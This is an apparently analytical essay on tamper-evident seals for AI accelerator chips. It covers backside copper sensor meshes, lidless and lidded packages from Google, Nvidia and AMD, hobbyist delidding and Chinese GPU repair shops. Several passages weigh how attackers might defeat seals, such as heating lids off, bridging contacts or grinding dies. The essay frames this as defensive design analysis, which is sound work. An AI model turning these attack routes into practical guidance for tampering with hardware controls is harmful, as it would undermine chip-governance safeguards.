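A shield from Kobe University and its partners is close to the design that the calculation supports. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a winding copper line buried in the back of a small cryptographic chip. The team thinned the wafer to 40 µm, etched trenches about 10 µm deep into it, lined them with silicon dioxide and filled them with copper. The lines are 15 µm wide and 10 µm apart, and copper-filled holes through the silicon connect them to a detector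 on the front.

The detector sends less than 150 billionths of an ampere through the line and raises an alarm when the current stops. In tests, cutting the copper with a laser triggered the alarm immediately. The copper also blocked an infrared laser that could disturb the circuits, and it greatly weakened the electrical signals a probe could pick up from the back.

The researchers did not test how well the shield conducts heat, and their chip produced very little. The chip measured 4 by 3 mm, and its cryptographic circuit drew 21.6 mA. Assuming a 1.2 V supply, which is typical for that generation of chip, the circuit used about 26 mW over 4 mm². That is a heat flux of about 0.65 W/cm², roughly a hundredth of the B200 case.

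The materials could carry much more heat. Copper conducts heat over three times as well as warm silicon, and the silicon between the lines provides a path around the oxide. A liner 1 µm thick would add at most 0.45 K at 1,000 W. An accelerator would also need an insulating film over the copper, because a metal TIM or a pad of graphene or carbon fibre could connect neighbouring lines, which might trigger a false alarm or let current bypass a cut. With a 1 µm oxide film on top, the shield would raise the temperature no more than the simple film design. Heat would not interfere much with detection, because the detector responds to a broken line and not to the small changes in resistance that occur as copper warms.

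The thin silicon is a greater concern. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* assumes an accelerator die 700 µm thick. That thickness adds about 3.6 K at 1,000 W, but it also lets heat spread sideways before it reaches the TIM. By a common rule of thumb, heat spreads outward on each side by about as much as it travels upward. Heat from a hot spot 0.5 mm wide would cover a square about 1.9 mm wide at the top of a 700 µm die, but only 0.58 mm wide at the top of a 40 µm die. Heat from the hot spot would therefore leave the thin die through about a tenth of the area, and every joint above it would add a larger temperature rise there.

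Keeping the full thickness would avoid this, but the holes from front to back would be difficult to make. In the Kobe chip they are 10 µm wide and 43 µm deep. At the same width, holes through 700 µm of silicon would be 70 times as deep as they are wide. Wider holes would be easier to make but would leave less space for the circuits.

A chip maker might instead bond a thick piece of plain silicon over the thinned die and its copper lines. The *Cross-Layer Analysis* model uses bond layers of 2.4 µm. Even if such a bond conducted heat no better than silicon dioxide, it would add only about 1.1 K at 1,000 W and 2.5 K at 2,300 W. The silicon above it would help heat spread sideways again. The lines would lie inside the silicon, where an attacker could reach them only by grinding. The process would still have to work across 8 cm² of silicon, about 67 times the area of the Kobe chip, and the copper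 would have to survive years of heating and cooling beside silicon that expands much less.

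## Accelerators built without a lid, from Google's TPU v4 to Nvidia's Hopper

In the calculations so far, the tamper layer sits directly on the backs of the dies. In some accelerators, the cooler already presses there, with only a layer of TIM in between. Google switched to this arrangement between two generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the accelerator it designs for its own data centers.

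### How Google dropped the lid

*Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling*, a Hot Chips slide deck by Padilla and Iyengar (2025), shows TPU v3 in a package with a lid and TPU v4 as a bare die. Both use copper cold plates with fine channels. The v3 plate rests on the lid. In v4 the silicon sits lower, so the plate has a pedestal, a raised block on its underside that reaches down to the die.

The change removed the lid and one of the two TIM layers. The pedestal puts some metal back between the silicon and the coolant, but it is part of the plate, so it adds no joint for heat to cross. A good TIM joint has about the same thermal resistance as 2 mm of copper, so a short pedestal adds less resistance than removing the joint eliminated.

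The lid also spread heat over a larger area before it reached the cooler, a benefit that v4 gave up. In jet-cooling tests in *High Efficiency Polymer based Direct Multi-jet Impingement Cooling Solution*, the lidded package ran cooler at very low flow, and the bare die ran cooler above 0.7 litres per minute. Slow coolant absorbs heat poorly, so the extra area helps, but at higher flow the added thermal resistance of the lid and its TIM outweighs that benefit. The crossover would be at a different flow for a cold plate on a large accelerator, but a lid should still become less useful as the cooler improves.

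Padilla and Iyengar say the bare die transfers heat better but give no figure for the gain. Google changed the plumbing at the same time. In v3, coolant passes through the cold plates in series, so the last chip receives coolant that the others have already warmed. In v4, the plates are in parallel, and a controlled valve regulates the flow.

This second change can have a large effect. For the MI355X, a 1,400 W accelerator, AMD recommends 2.1 litres per minute of a water and glycol mixture. At that flow, the coolant warms by about 10 K as it passes one module. A second module in series would therefore lose a fifth of the 50 K budget before its own heat was added. Any measured improvement from v3 to v4 would thus combine the effects of the package and the plumbing.

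According to the slides, TPU v3 had 1.6 times the thermal design power of the air-cooled v2. Its clock frequency was 30 percent higher. Some press accounts mistakenly attribute the 1.6-fold increase to v4. Liquid cooling made the increase possible, but v3 had a lid, so the increase is not evidence about bare dies. Part of the extra power probably went to new circuits, since Google fitted a second matrix unit into each core of v3 (Jouppi, 2025, in *Architectures for the AI Era*).

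### Which other accelerators have no lid

Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, is the best-known case. In 2022 the hardware site ServeTheHome photographed the SXM5 version, a module that plugs flat onto a server board. The pictures show the exposed compute die in the center, with six smaller packages around it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports that a chip enthusiast measured the die from one of them at about 823 mm².

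HotHardware gives the chip's maximum power as 700 W. If all of it left through the compute die, the heat flux would be about 85 W/cm², compared with 62.5 W/cm² in the B200 example, because the B200 spreads its higher power over two dies. At 85 W/cm², a sensor plate's extra TIM joint would add more than 4 K.

AMD's MI300X has a lid and so does not belong on a list of bare-die accelerators, even though it was photographed at a trade show with its dies exposed. The captions in ServeTheHome's *Giagantic AMD APU at SC23 Meet the AMD MI300A and MI300X* describe those samples as "delidded". *3.5D Packaging for Heterogeneous Integration* (Buch, 2024), a presentation by an AMD packaging engineer, includes a drawing of the MI300X with a lid over its dies and indium as TIM1.

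For the same reason, it is unclear whether the earlier MI250X ships without a lid. AnandTech's *AMD's Instinct MI250X Ready for Deployment at Supercomputing* shows its exposed dies beside a liquid-cooled server blade, but the product may not ship that way.

The MI355X, a successor to the MI300X, is harder to classify. AMD's brochure describes the GPUs as "supplied with bare GPU dies", and server vendors then install the cold plates. This may mean that the package has no lid, or only that the module arrives without a cooler. A drawing of the package would show whether it has a lid.

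AMD's Versal is a family of reconfigurable chips that includes models for AI. According to AMD's *Flip-Chip Packages* (2026), most Versal packages are lidless with a stiffener ring, and some are lidded. AMD uses the term "bare-die" only for a third type, although all packages without a lid expose the silicon to the cooler.

TPU v4, the H100 SXM5 module and the lidless Versal packages are therefore confirmed cases. But Nvidia's next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, both have heat spreaders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*.

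### Stiffener rings and clamping force

AMD says the stiffener ring on its lidless packages also guides the heat sink into position. Because the ring can stand higher than the die, the cooler needs an "island" that fits inside the ring to reach the die, like the pedestal on Google's cold plate.

The cooling advantage is better established than how a ring compares with a lid. Xilinx (2022), a chip maker now part of AMD, rates lidless packages with a ring as more rigid than lidded ones, and this rigidity helps the solder joints between package and circuit board survive. Embedded Computing Design claims only that the ring resists warping as a lid does. Xilinx concedes that a lid protects the die better. A ring also can do little about a cooler that presses badly on the silicon.

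AMD's *Thermal Solution Considerations* recommends that the cooler press on its reconfigurable chips at 20 to 50 psi, whether or not they have a lid, with four mounting holes to keep the pressure even. On a die the size of the H100's, that pressure would equal the weight of about 12 to 29 kg. For the SP5100 chipset, a much smaller and older chip, AMD limits the load to 6 pounds to avoid cracking the die or its solder joints.

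Silicon withstands far more than 50 psi if the load is even. It cracks when it bends or when the load falls on an edge, which can happen if someone fully tightens one screw before starting on the others. ServeTheHome learned that five of the H100's six outer packages are working HBM, while the sixth is there for manufacturing yield or structural support. The sixth may help spread the load evenly.

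An exposed die can crack when the package is tested after assembly, or when the heat sink is then attached. Low, Singh and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical and board level reliability considerations of lidless flip chip BGA packaging*, note that both steps can put a lot of stress on the die. A sensor film on the silicon would have to survive the same handling. If the test equipment scratched a sensor line, the chip maker would have to scrap a working accelerator or ship it unsealed.

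Installers tighten the screws on GPU modules carefully. When ServeTheHome fitted eight of Nvidia's older P100 modules, someone who had worked on large clusters warned its staff not to use an ordinary screwdriver, because too much torque can crack the GPU. The site had also heard second-hand from server makers that the margin was around 15 percent. For the H100, Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU baseboard* specifies tightening the screws in two rounds, first to about 0.1 newton-metres and then to between 0.58 and 0.62. Those screws hold the finished module to its board, so the limits protect other parts as well as the die.

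These precautions restrict the design of a seal. A one-way screw, for instance, would have to reach the correct torque on the first attempt, because the technician could not loosen it. The precautions do not show that bare dies often crack in service. Padilla and Iyengar report 99.999 percent uptime for Google's liquid-cooled fleet since 2020, although that fleet mixes lidded and bare packages, and the figure would not include dies that broke during assembly.

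### What is left to hold a sensor

To reach the silicon of an H100, an attacker has to take off the cooler and wipe away the thermal interface material (TIM). If the package had a lid, they would also have to remove it without breaking the dies. After tampering with the H100, the attacker could apply fresh TIM and refit the cooler. An inspector who found the new TIM could not easily tell an attack from a repair.

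A lid would also have given the chip maker somewhere to put a sensor. The maker could attach a mesh to the lid, connect it through the substrate and test it before the package left the factory. Without a lid, the only package part at that height is the stiffener ring, which surrounds the dies but does not cover them.

The ring could still hold electrical contacts that open when someone lifts the cooler. They would be outside the main heat path, so they would use almost none of the 50 K. But an attacker could drill through the cold plate without lifting it, and one who knew where the contacts were might bridge them first. The version of IBM's 4758 that relied mainly on such a contact did not reach level 4 for physical security.

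That leaves the back of the silicon, where the chip maker could deposit a film, and the cooler, which the chip maker often does not supply. Server vendors buy cold plates for the MI355X from either of two qualified suppliers, and AMD presents the vendors' freedom to use their own cooling technology as an advantage. Google's engineers likewise want at least two suppliers for each important cooling part and a separate company to assemble the system.

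### The cold plate as a sealed cover

One reply is that an accelerator without a lid still has a thick copper cold plate over its dies, and that this plate could serve as the seal. A manufacturer could wrap a mesh over the plate's top and sides and connect it to a detector on the board. The heat enters the coolant below the mesh, so even ordinary polyimide would do, and the mesh would add no layer between the transistors and the coolant. Thermally, this is much better than putting any film between the die and the plate.

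The cover would have gaps at the coolant ports and along its lower edge. A tool pushed through a port would reach the fins and then the copper base, so the designer would have to decide whether to put a sensor in the base too. A sensor lead there would sit in the heat path, though the copper around it could carry most of the heat. The joint along the lower edge would have to tolerate the package bending without triggering false alarms. The circuit board under the package would need its own mesh.

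The manufacturer of this part would then have to meet the standards of both a cooling company and a security company. Small details of the contact surface affect the temperature. Embedded Computing Design describes a crosshatch pattern, patented by AMD, on the underside of heat sinks for lidless packages that thins the thermal interface material. A second supplier would have to reproduce the sensor, the surface and the channels. It would also have to keep the sensor layout secret, unless the detector worked even when attackers knew the layout. The secret would be easier to keep with one supplier, but a fault or shortage there could stop accelerator production.

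If a server vendor attaches the cold plate, the chip travels from its maker to the vendor with nothing over the silicon. An attacker could tamper with it on the way or at the vendor's plant, and the cover would then seal the tampering in. The chip maker could reduce the risk by installing the secret key only after the cover is on, but every plant that fits covers would then need secure equipment for loading keys and staff whom the other parties trust.

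Google designs the TPU, sets the requirements for the cold plate and runs the data center, so it could coordinate a sealed design more easily than AMD and dozens of server vendors could. But if the purpose were to verify what Google computes, outsiders would have little reason to trust a seal fitted under Google's direction unless they watched the fitting or could test the result.

A simpler arrangement may be possible with Nvidia's modules, in which one company fits and seals the cover before the module reaches the server vendor. Lenovo's *Install an H100 GPU* tells technicians that the GPU and heat sink are one part and must not be separated. Dell gives the same instruction for the H100 and H800. In Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, the technician lifts each GPU into place by handles screwed into its cold plate. Field staff already replace the chip and cooler together, so a permanent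 seal between the two would not change their routine. However, server vendors would lose their choice of cold plate, and a clogged channel or a leak could mean sending back the whole accelerator.

Certification would have to cover the assembled unit, because testing a cold plate on its own shows little about the edge joint, the screws or the connection to the detector. Plates from two suppliers would probably count as two versions under FIPS, each needing tests and a listing. A laboratory would also have to check that coolant pressure and repeated heating do not disturb the sensors. Even ordinary leak testing lacks an agreed basis, and Padilla and Iyengar call for standard test processes for leaks and pressure joints.

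Their test sequence also makes it hard to decide when to seal the chip. The supplier tests the cold plate, the integrator tests the assembled subsystem, and the data center tests the whole system. If the chip is sealed before the integrator's test, any fault found in that test would mean losing a sealed unit. Sealing it afterwards avoids that loss, but leaves the silicon open to more people for longer.

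A chip maker could take over much of this work by fitting a microchannel lid, a single part that serves as both lid and cold plate. Topology Research Institute's *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Ignite the Cooling Revolution 3.0* (2025) discusses the technology for Rubin, as a response to chips above 2,300 W. The lid is meant for cooling, but a maker that attached it in its own packaging plant could also add the sensor and load the key there. The maker would then be responsible for the plumbing as well, and if the lid leaked, it could have to replace the most expensive package in the server.

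## Lid removal by hobbyists and repair shops

A sensor built into a lid would be of little use if attackers could take the lid off and put it back unnoticed. Most of the public evidence on removing lids comes from desktop computer owners, who have been doing it since 2012 to make their processors run cooler, and some comes from workshops that repair data-center GPUs.

### How delidding became routine

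Intel's 2011 desktop processors had solder between the die and the lid. The next generation, Ivy Bridge, ran hotter than buyers expected when it came out in April 2012, and people who opened the processors found paste under the lid instead. TechPowerUp's *Ivy Bridge Temperatures Could Be Linked To TIM Inside Integrated Heatspreader* (2012) noted that paste transfers heat slightly less well than solder but makes the lid safer to remove, since removing a soldered lid could rip the die off the package. With paste, the lid's main attachment was a line of adhesive around its edge, which a razor blade could cut.

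Puget Systems, an American computer builder, tried removing processor lids in 2012 because it was considering selling the service. Its staff opened three Core i7-3770K processors, replaced the paste and glued the lids back on, partly because the lid stops a heat sink from crushing the die. They used one processor for practice. Another could no longer use one of the computer's four memory slots, so they ran the main tests on the third.

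The benefit varied a lot. Under load, the third processor ran 2.5 °C cooler in a liquid-cooled computer and 3.5 or 7.5 °C cooler in a quiet air-cooled one, depending on the graphics hardware. The practice processor had improved by 10 °C. It had started about 7 °C hotter than the third, but the two ended up within 1 °C of each other. Puget Systems inferred that Intel's factory had applied the paste badly to the practice processor and well to the third. It decided not to offer the service because the gain was unpredictable and its staff had damaged a processor despite taking care.

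Roman Hartung, a German overclocker (someone who runs processors above their rated speed) known online as der8auer, also damaged a chip with a razor blade. He cut too deep into one of his best processors and left it with only eight working PCIe lanes, the connections that carry data to a graphics card. In response he designed the Delid Die Mate, a small vice that holds the processor and the lid so that neither can slip. It launched in November 2015 at £62.99, according to bit-tech. A rival tool, the Rockit 88, cost about £24, and Hartung's second version cost €29.90. In his announcement on an overclocking forum, Hartung said that the job took about a minute per chip and that the same tool could be used to glue the lid back on.

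Intel returned to solder in 2018 with the Core i9-9900K. GamesBeat's *Why Intel is soldering CPUs again* discusses the theories that the company had given it up to save money, to avoid cracks in the solder, or to use fewer metals from conflict zones. Intel says all its desktop processors from the 11th generation onward have solder under the lid.

Solder cools the die better, which leaves less reason to delid, and it holds the lid on more firmly, but hobbyists kept delidding anyway. In PC Gamer's *Watch a professional overclocker delid and sand down an Intel Core i9-9900K*, Hartung removes the lid and then grinds 0.20 mm off a die 0.87 mm thick to shorten the path for heat. The die still worked with almost a quarter of its silicon gone. The grinding matters more for security than the delidding, because attackers who want to probe transistors through the back of a die often thin it first.

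AMD's soldered lids were harder to remove at first. TechPowerUp reported that Hartung destroyed three first-generation Ryzen 7 processors before he removed the lid from one without damaging the processor, which then ran only 2 °C cooler. For the Ryzen 7000 series of 2022, he helped develop a tool with Thermal Grizzly, a German cooling company where he is now a managing director. In the tool's data sheet, Thermal Grizzly warns that removing a soldered lid takes many times as much force as removing one with paste. Heat makes the job easier, because indium, the usual solder, melts at about 157 °C.

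The equipment remains cheap. Caseking's *Thermal Grizzly Ryzen 7000 Delid-Die-Mate* lists the delidding tool at €71.90. HotHardware's *Ryzen 9 9950X3D Delidded With Clothes Iron And Fishing Line* describes an amateur who used household items instead to take the lid off one of AMD's most expensive desktop processors, which still ran afterwards.

### Temperatures before and after

Delidding helped Ryzen 7000 much more than the first Ryzen, mainly because of the newer lid. AMD made it unusually thick to keep the package as tall as the previous one, so that older coolers would still fit. According to Thermal Grizzly, the lid is also smaller, at about 910 mm² compared with 1,300 mm² before. *Delidding Ryzen 7900X Lowers Temps by 20 Degrees, Increases OC Headroom* (Peak, 2022) describes Hartung's test of the Ryzen 9 7900X. With the cooler directly on the dies, the processor ran at least 20 °C cooler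 under load and used over 30 W less. Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen 9 7900X Delidded* reports that he could then run all 12 cores at 5.50 GHz.

In a later test of the 16-core Ryzen 9 9950X3D, Hartung used the same liquid cooler, settings and benchmarks before and after removing the lid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D runs 23 degrees cooler*. At standard settings, the temperature under load fell from 88 to 65 °C and the power from about 310 to 290 W, probably because cooler transistors leak less current. When he ran the delidded processor beyond standard settings, it was up to 9 percent faster but used 73 percent more power.

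Overclock3D's *Pro Overclockers Delids Intel’s $3000 28-Core Xeon W-3175X Processor* and Wccftech's *Delidded Intel Core i9-14900K CPU Runs 13C Cooler* report two more results.

| Processor | Under the lid | Work done | Cooler under load by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-3770K | Paste | New paste, lid refitted | 2.5 to 10 °C |
| Intel Xeon W-3175X | Paste | Liquid metal in place of paste | almost 9 °C on average |
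| AMD Ryzen 7, first generation | Solder | Lid removed | 2 °C |
| Intel Core i9-14900K | Solder | Lid removed | 13 °C |
| AMD Ryzen 9 7900X | Solder | Lid removed | at least 20 °C |
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D | Solder | Lid removed | 23 °C |

An accelerator would gain less from delidding than the last two rows show. The figures for the 9950X3D imply that delidding removed about 0.066 K/W of thermal resistance, three times the total that a 2,300 W accelerator can tolerate. The reduction was so large because most of the heat leaves through two compute dies of about 0.7 cm² each. The same improvement per unit area would be about 0.006 K/W over the 16 cm² of silicon in a B200, or 6 K at 1,000 W, which agrees with Bizo's estimate of 5 to 10 °C. Even 6 K might be enough to make a data-center operator want the lid off, so an operator who removed a lid that held a sensor could have an innocent reason.

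Most of these tests come from Hartung, who has sold delidding tools since 2015, and few of them cover more than one processor. Puget Systems had less to gain from a good result and found smaller improvements, but it also kept the lid, which may also explain the difference. Hartung's company has to replace processors that fail, so its sales are better evidence than his videos that chips survive.

### Delidded processors with a warranty

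Thermal Grizzly began selling delidded processors in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The ultra-rare Ryzen 7 9800X3D now available delidded for $599* reports that the first was the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, which cost $599 before tax, about $100 more than AMD's list price. Thermal Grizzly's staff buy ordinary retail processors, clamp batches of them in delidding tools, heat them in an oven until the lids come away, and then test each one. The buyer receives the delidded processor, its old lid, a record of the test and a microscope image.

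Delidding voids AMD's or Intel's warranty, so Thermal Grizzly offers its own 24-month warranty on the processors it delids. Its *Manufacturer's Warranty, Warranty, and Guarantee* excludes physical damage to the silicon, any damage to the package's circuit board, and damage from liquid metal that reaches nearby components. Liquid metal, a thermal interface material popular among hobbyists, conducts electricity and can cause a short circuit. Buyers can crack the exposed die when they fit a cooler. This often happened with AMD's early Athlon processors, which had no lid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Thermal Grizzly pops the top on Ryzen 7 9850X3Ds for you*.

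The price in 2025 suggests that the company ruined fewer than roughly one chip in six. Each ruined chip cost it up to about $500, so at that rate the losses would have used up the extra $100 it charged for each of the other five. The true rate was presumably much lower, because that $100 also had to cover labour, testing and warranty claims. This assumes the company did not sell at a loss to promote its coolers.

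Prices have since risen. In 2026, Tom's Hardware found the 9800X3D at $794.43 and the 9950X3D at $1,168.83, and Club386's *Thermal Grizzly now offers delidded AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 CPUs* gives €1,199 for the newer 9950X3D2. Higher prices could cover more losses, so they are weaker evidence about the failure rate. But Thermal Grizzly's range has grown, which would be unlikely if many chips were failing. Its August 2026 data sheet lists six models, four from AMD and two from Intel.

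### Repair shops for Nvidia's A100 and H100

In China, independent workshops repair accelerators that Nvidia may not legally sell or service there. About a dozen firms do this work, according to two of them in Shenzhen cited in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. They mostly repair the H100, but also the older A100 and other chips.

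One of the two firms had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners set up a separate company that now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. It has a test room with space for 256 servers, where it can reproduce the conditions in a customer's data center. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 chips a month, for about 10 percent of a chip's original price.

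If both firms worked at full capacity all year, they would repair 8,400 chips. The figures come from the firms, and the sources would not give their names, although the trade is legal in China. Demand comes partly from heavy use. Industry sources told Reuters that some of these GPUs had run around the clock for years and that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. They said that outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under warranty. A spokesperson for Nvidia called using restricted products without its approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically."

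The services include software tests, fan repairs, replacement of broken parts, and finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory. Reuters does not mention lid removal, and the SXM5 version of the H100 has no lid. On a gaming card, the memory chips sit on the circuit board, where a technician can replace them one by one. The H100's memory is inside the package, and replacing a stack there would be far more delicate. It is unclear whether the shops do this or repair memory only on other products.

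The repair trade is good evidence that skilled people are available, though it is weak evidence about lids. Any work on the board beneath an H100's cooler probably means taking the cooler off and later pressing it back onto a bare die of more than 800 mm². Shops that handle hundreds of modules a month, and can test them under load afterwards, already have much of the skill and equipment that an organised attempt to open accelerators would need. These shops also complicate inspection, because if owners in a country cannot send faulty accelerators to Nvidia, a broken seal may only mean that a local shop repaired the board.

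### Survival, cost and concealment

People who say that "lids come off easily" may mean that someone can remove a lid without killing the chip, that the work is cheap, or that it leaves no trace. An attacker who wants to keep computing with a chip after defeating its controls needs the chip to survive. One who wants to do this to thousands of chips also needs the work to be cheap, and one who expects inspections has to hide the removal.

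Ordinary desktop chips can survive lid removal, though sometimes with partial damage. Hobbyists have delidded Intel and AMD processors with either paste or solder under the lid, and a company now guarantees the result for two years. One processor lost the use of a memory slot and another lost PCIe lanes, but both still ran, and a quick check that the computer starts might have missed the damage. An accelerator with one dead memory stack or data link could likewise remain useful to an attacker but be much less valuable in a large training run.

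The tools for these processors also cost less than €100 and take minutes to use. For an accelerator, ruined chips would cost far more than the tool. Traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200 GPUs cost more than 3 million yuan in China, or about $52,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. If an attacker ruined one GPU in ten, each success would cost about $5,800 in lost chips, roughly two to four times what the first Shenzhen firm charges for a repair. If the attacker ruined three for each success, as in Hartung's first attempts on Ryzen, each success would cost about $157,000.

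These cases offer little evidence about whether someone can open a package without leaving a trace. None of the hobbyists was trying to hide the work, and none of the lids carried a seal. Puget Systems glued its lids back with gasket sealant from a tube, which was good enough for a working computer. No one had a reason to check the result, but an inspector who compared the edge with a factory photograph might have noticed the difference at once.

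The limited evidence suggests that hiding a lid's removal would take extra effort. Thermal Grizzly's *AMD TG Delidded CPU* warns that small cracks or chips may appear on the circuit board or the dies, though they do not affect how the processor works, even when specialists remove the lid with purpose-made tools. The company also forbids buyers to refit the original lid, because liquid metal or another thermal interface material cannot fill the gap between it and the dies. When it launched the range in 2025, it had said the old lid could still be used. A forger would need to fill the gap with new solder of the right thickness and then match the adhesive around the edge. A well-equipped workshop might manage both, since chip makers do the same on their production lines, but hobbyists have no reason to try.

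The chip's temperature could also reveal that the lid had been removed. Puget Systems' processors ran 2.5 to 10 °C cooler with new paste, so a monitor that had recorded each chip's temperature and power since the chip was new might detect the change. Comparing the chip with others of the same model would not be enough, because two untouched processors differed by about 7 °C. Routine maintenance, such as replacing the TIM under the cold plate, would also change the readings.

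### Would a large package survive?

An accelerator package may be much harder to open than a desktop processor because it has far more silicon under the lid. If the force needed to break the solder grows with the solder's area, a B200 would need about ten times as much force as the compute dies of a Ryzen 9. A lid that came off unevenly could also damage the fine connections between the closely spaced dies, such as Rubin's silicon bridges. Removing the lid also removes the part that kept the package flat.

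The largest processor in the table partly supports this objection. Overclock3D reports that removing the lid from the Xeon W-3175X took enormous force and several attempts, even with a custom tool, because the glued area was so large. The processor survived, but all its cores are on one die, so its survival is not evidence about the connections between dies.

Heating the processor avoids part of the problem, because it loosens every solder joint at once. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen Threadripper 3960X, 3970X Meet Scalpel For Zen 2 Delidding Operation* describes a processor with four compute dies around a larger central one, all soldered to the lid with indium. Hartung cut the adhesive, warmed the processor in an oven for several minutes and lifted the lid off. The heat need not harm an accelerator, since manufacturers commonly heat packages to well over 200 °C when soldering them to circuit boards.

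People have publicly removed the lids of other large packages, but these cases are weak evidence of whether a chip can survive the process. TechSpot reports on someone who opened an Intel Sapphire Rapids server processor, which has four dies soldered to the lid, and then pulled the dies off to see what was underneath. The delidded MI300X samples that AMD showed at a trade fair were for display and did not need to work. Large size and multiple dies probably raise the failure rate, perhaps by a lot, but there is no clear reason to think they make survival impossible. An attacker can accept many ruined chips if the goal is one secret key, but not if it is thousands of working accelerators.

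A seal could also make it harder to remove the lid by heating it. A temperature sensor near an accelerator die could have a higher limit than the 90 °C of IBM's card and still respond well below 157 °C, the melting point of indium. An attacker would then have to disable the sensor first or pull the lid off cold, which takes much more force and is more likely to break something. This would work even if the sensor could not detect the lid moving. None of the hobbyists' chips had this protection.

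A fair test would therefore use finished accelerators with the seal active and its battery connected. The team trying to open them should have spare units to practise on, because the failure rate on Hartung's first three Ryzen chips would have been a misleading guide to his later work. For each attempt, the testers would record whether the key was still there after the lid came off, how long the attempt took and what equipment it required. They would then run the chip at full power for several weeks, checking every memory stack and data link.

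A separate trial is needed to test whether lid removal can be concealed. Inspectors would receive a mix of untouched accelerators, ones the team had opened and closed again, and ones that had been through normal servicing, without knowing which were which. The trial would measure how often they missed a unit the team had opened and how often they wrongly flagged an untouched or normally serviced one.

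The number of units tested also matters. If a team attacked 30 accelerators and failed every time, the true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At $52,000 each, those accelerators would cost about $1.6 million. An attacker with a 10 percent success rate would need ten accelerators on average to get one key. Those would cost about $520,000, which a state could easily afford.

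## The return of the lid in Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia sold its H100 module with a bare compute die, but the B200 and B300 in the later Blackwell generation have lids. Their successor, Rubin, also has one. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that Rubin was ramping up to full production. A Rubin GPU can give off 2,300 W, more than three times as much as an H100. Nvidia put a lid and an extra layer of thermal interface material (TIM) back into the heat path just as the heat was becoming harder to remove. The most likely reason for bringing back the lid is mechanical strength.

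### Why larger packages bend

The H100 has one large compute die. Blackwell and Rubin each have two, both close to the largest size a chip factory can print, along with eight stacks of HBM. The dies sit on an interposer, a layer that carries the connections between them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that assembles these packages, at first made interposers from a single slab of silicon. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) puts the practical limit for such a slab at about 3.5 times the area of the largest printable die, because thin silicon is brittle and bigger pieces are harder to handle. For Blackwell, TSMC switched to a mostly organic interposer with small embedded silicon bridges. The bridges between the two compute dies carry 10 terabytes per second.

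Organic material is less brittle than silicon but expands more when heated. Suppose 50 mm of silicon sits on an organic substrate that expands by 15 parts per million per kelvin. When both warm by 60 K, the silicon grows by about 8 µm and the substrate by 45 µm. Solder holds the two together, so the package bends. For a given curvature, the bow increases with the square of the width, so a package that bows by 0.1 mm across 50 mm would bow by 0.4 mm across 100 mm.

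Patel and colleagues list this warpage among the problems that delayed Blackwell in 2024. They also relay rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top metal layers of the die.

A lid resists the bending because adhesive fixes its rim to the substrate, so the substrate cannot bend without bending the lid too. The lid's copper is also roughly five times as stiff as the substrate's laminate. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), reports that the B200 and B300 rely on the lid alone to prevent warping, while Rubin's design adds a stiffener. The lid returned with the larger package, which suggests that Nvidia brought it back to prevent warping, though this is an inference.

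Even larger packages have caused more trouble. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had dropped Rubin Ultra, a planned version of Rubin with four compute dies. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns about manufacturing. According to Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging*, observers suspect warpage, because a few micrometres of bending can stop a die from reaching all the connections beneath it. Nvidia had not commented, so the cause is unconfirmed. At a packaging conference in 2026, SemiAnalysis saw severe warpage in an Intel test package 240 mm square.

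### Rubin's lid, as planned and as built

In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described Rubin's lid as a module of two separate pieces. A liquid-metal TIM2 would fill the gap between the lid and the cold plate, and both surfaces would be gold-plated to prevent corrosion. Chu and colleagues call the metal indium, but pure indium would be solid at a GPU's operating temperature. It is presumably an alloy with gallium, which corrodes copper.

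The design has since changed, according to *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (August 2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce wrote that Nvidia had chosen a two-piece heat spreader for better cooling, but adopted a single piece as an interim solution because of problems such as substrate warpage. If the two pieces would have met in a seam, the package could have flexed there, so a single piece should resist bending better. TrendForce also reports that one company, Jentech, currently makes all of Rubin's heat spreaders.

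It is less clear whether Nvidia kept the liquid metal. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Fully Switch to Graphene Thermal Pads* (2026), a blog post from the materials vendor Semicorex, claims that in May Nvidia replaced it with graphene pads in the standard version and kept it only for a more powerful one. Tom's Hardware still described Rubin as using liquid metal after that. *Nvidia Vera Rubin issues reportedly cleared, supply chain eyes 3Q26 ramp*, from the Taiwanese trade outlet DIGITIMES, cites supply-chain sources who said Nvidia had largely resolved design issues tied to a change in the cooling architecture. This is consistent with a late change to either the lid or the TIM.

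If TrendForce is right, Nvidia accepted somewhat worse cooling in exchange for a flat package that it could manufacture. A chipmaker can therefore give up some cooling when the benefit is large enough. A temperature rise of a few kelvins would not by itself rule out a tamper layer, but somebody would have to want the layer as much as Nvidia wanted a flat package.

### Frore's case for removing the lid

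Operators have a reason to remove the lid because it holds back heat. Frore Systems' *Chip to Chiller*, a white paper from July 2026, estimates the value of better cooling in tokens per watt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces, and an operator with a fixed power supply can sell more of them if each watt yields more.

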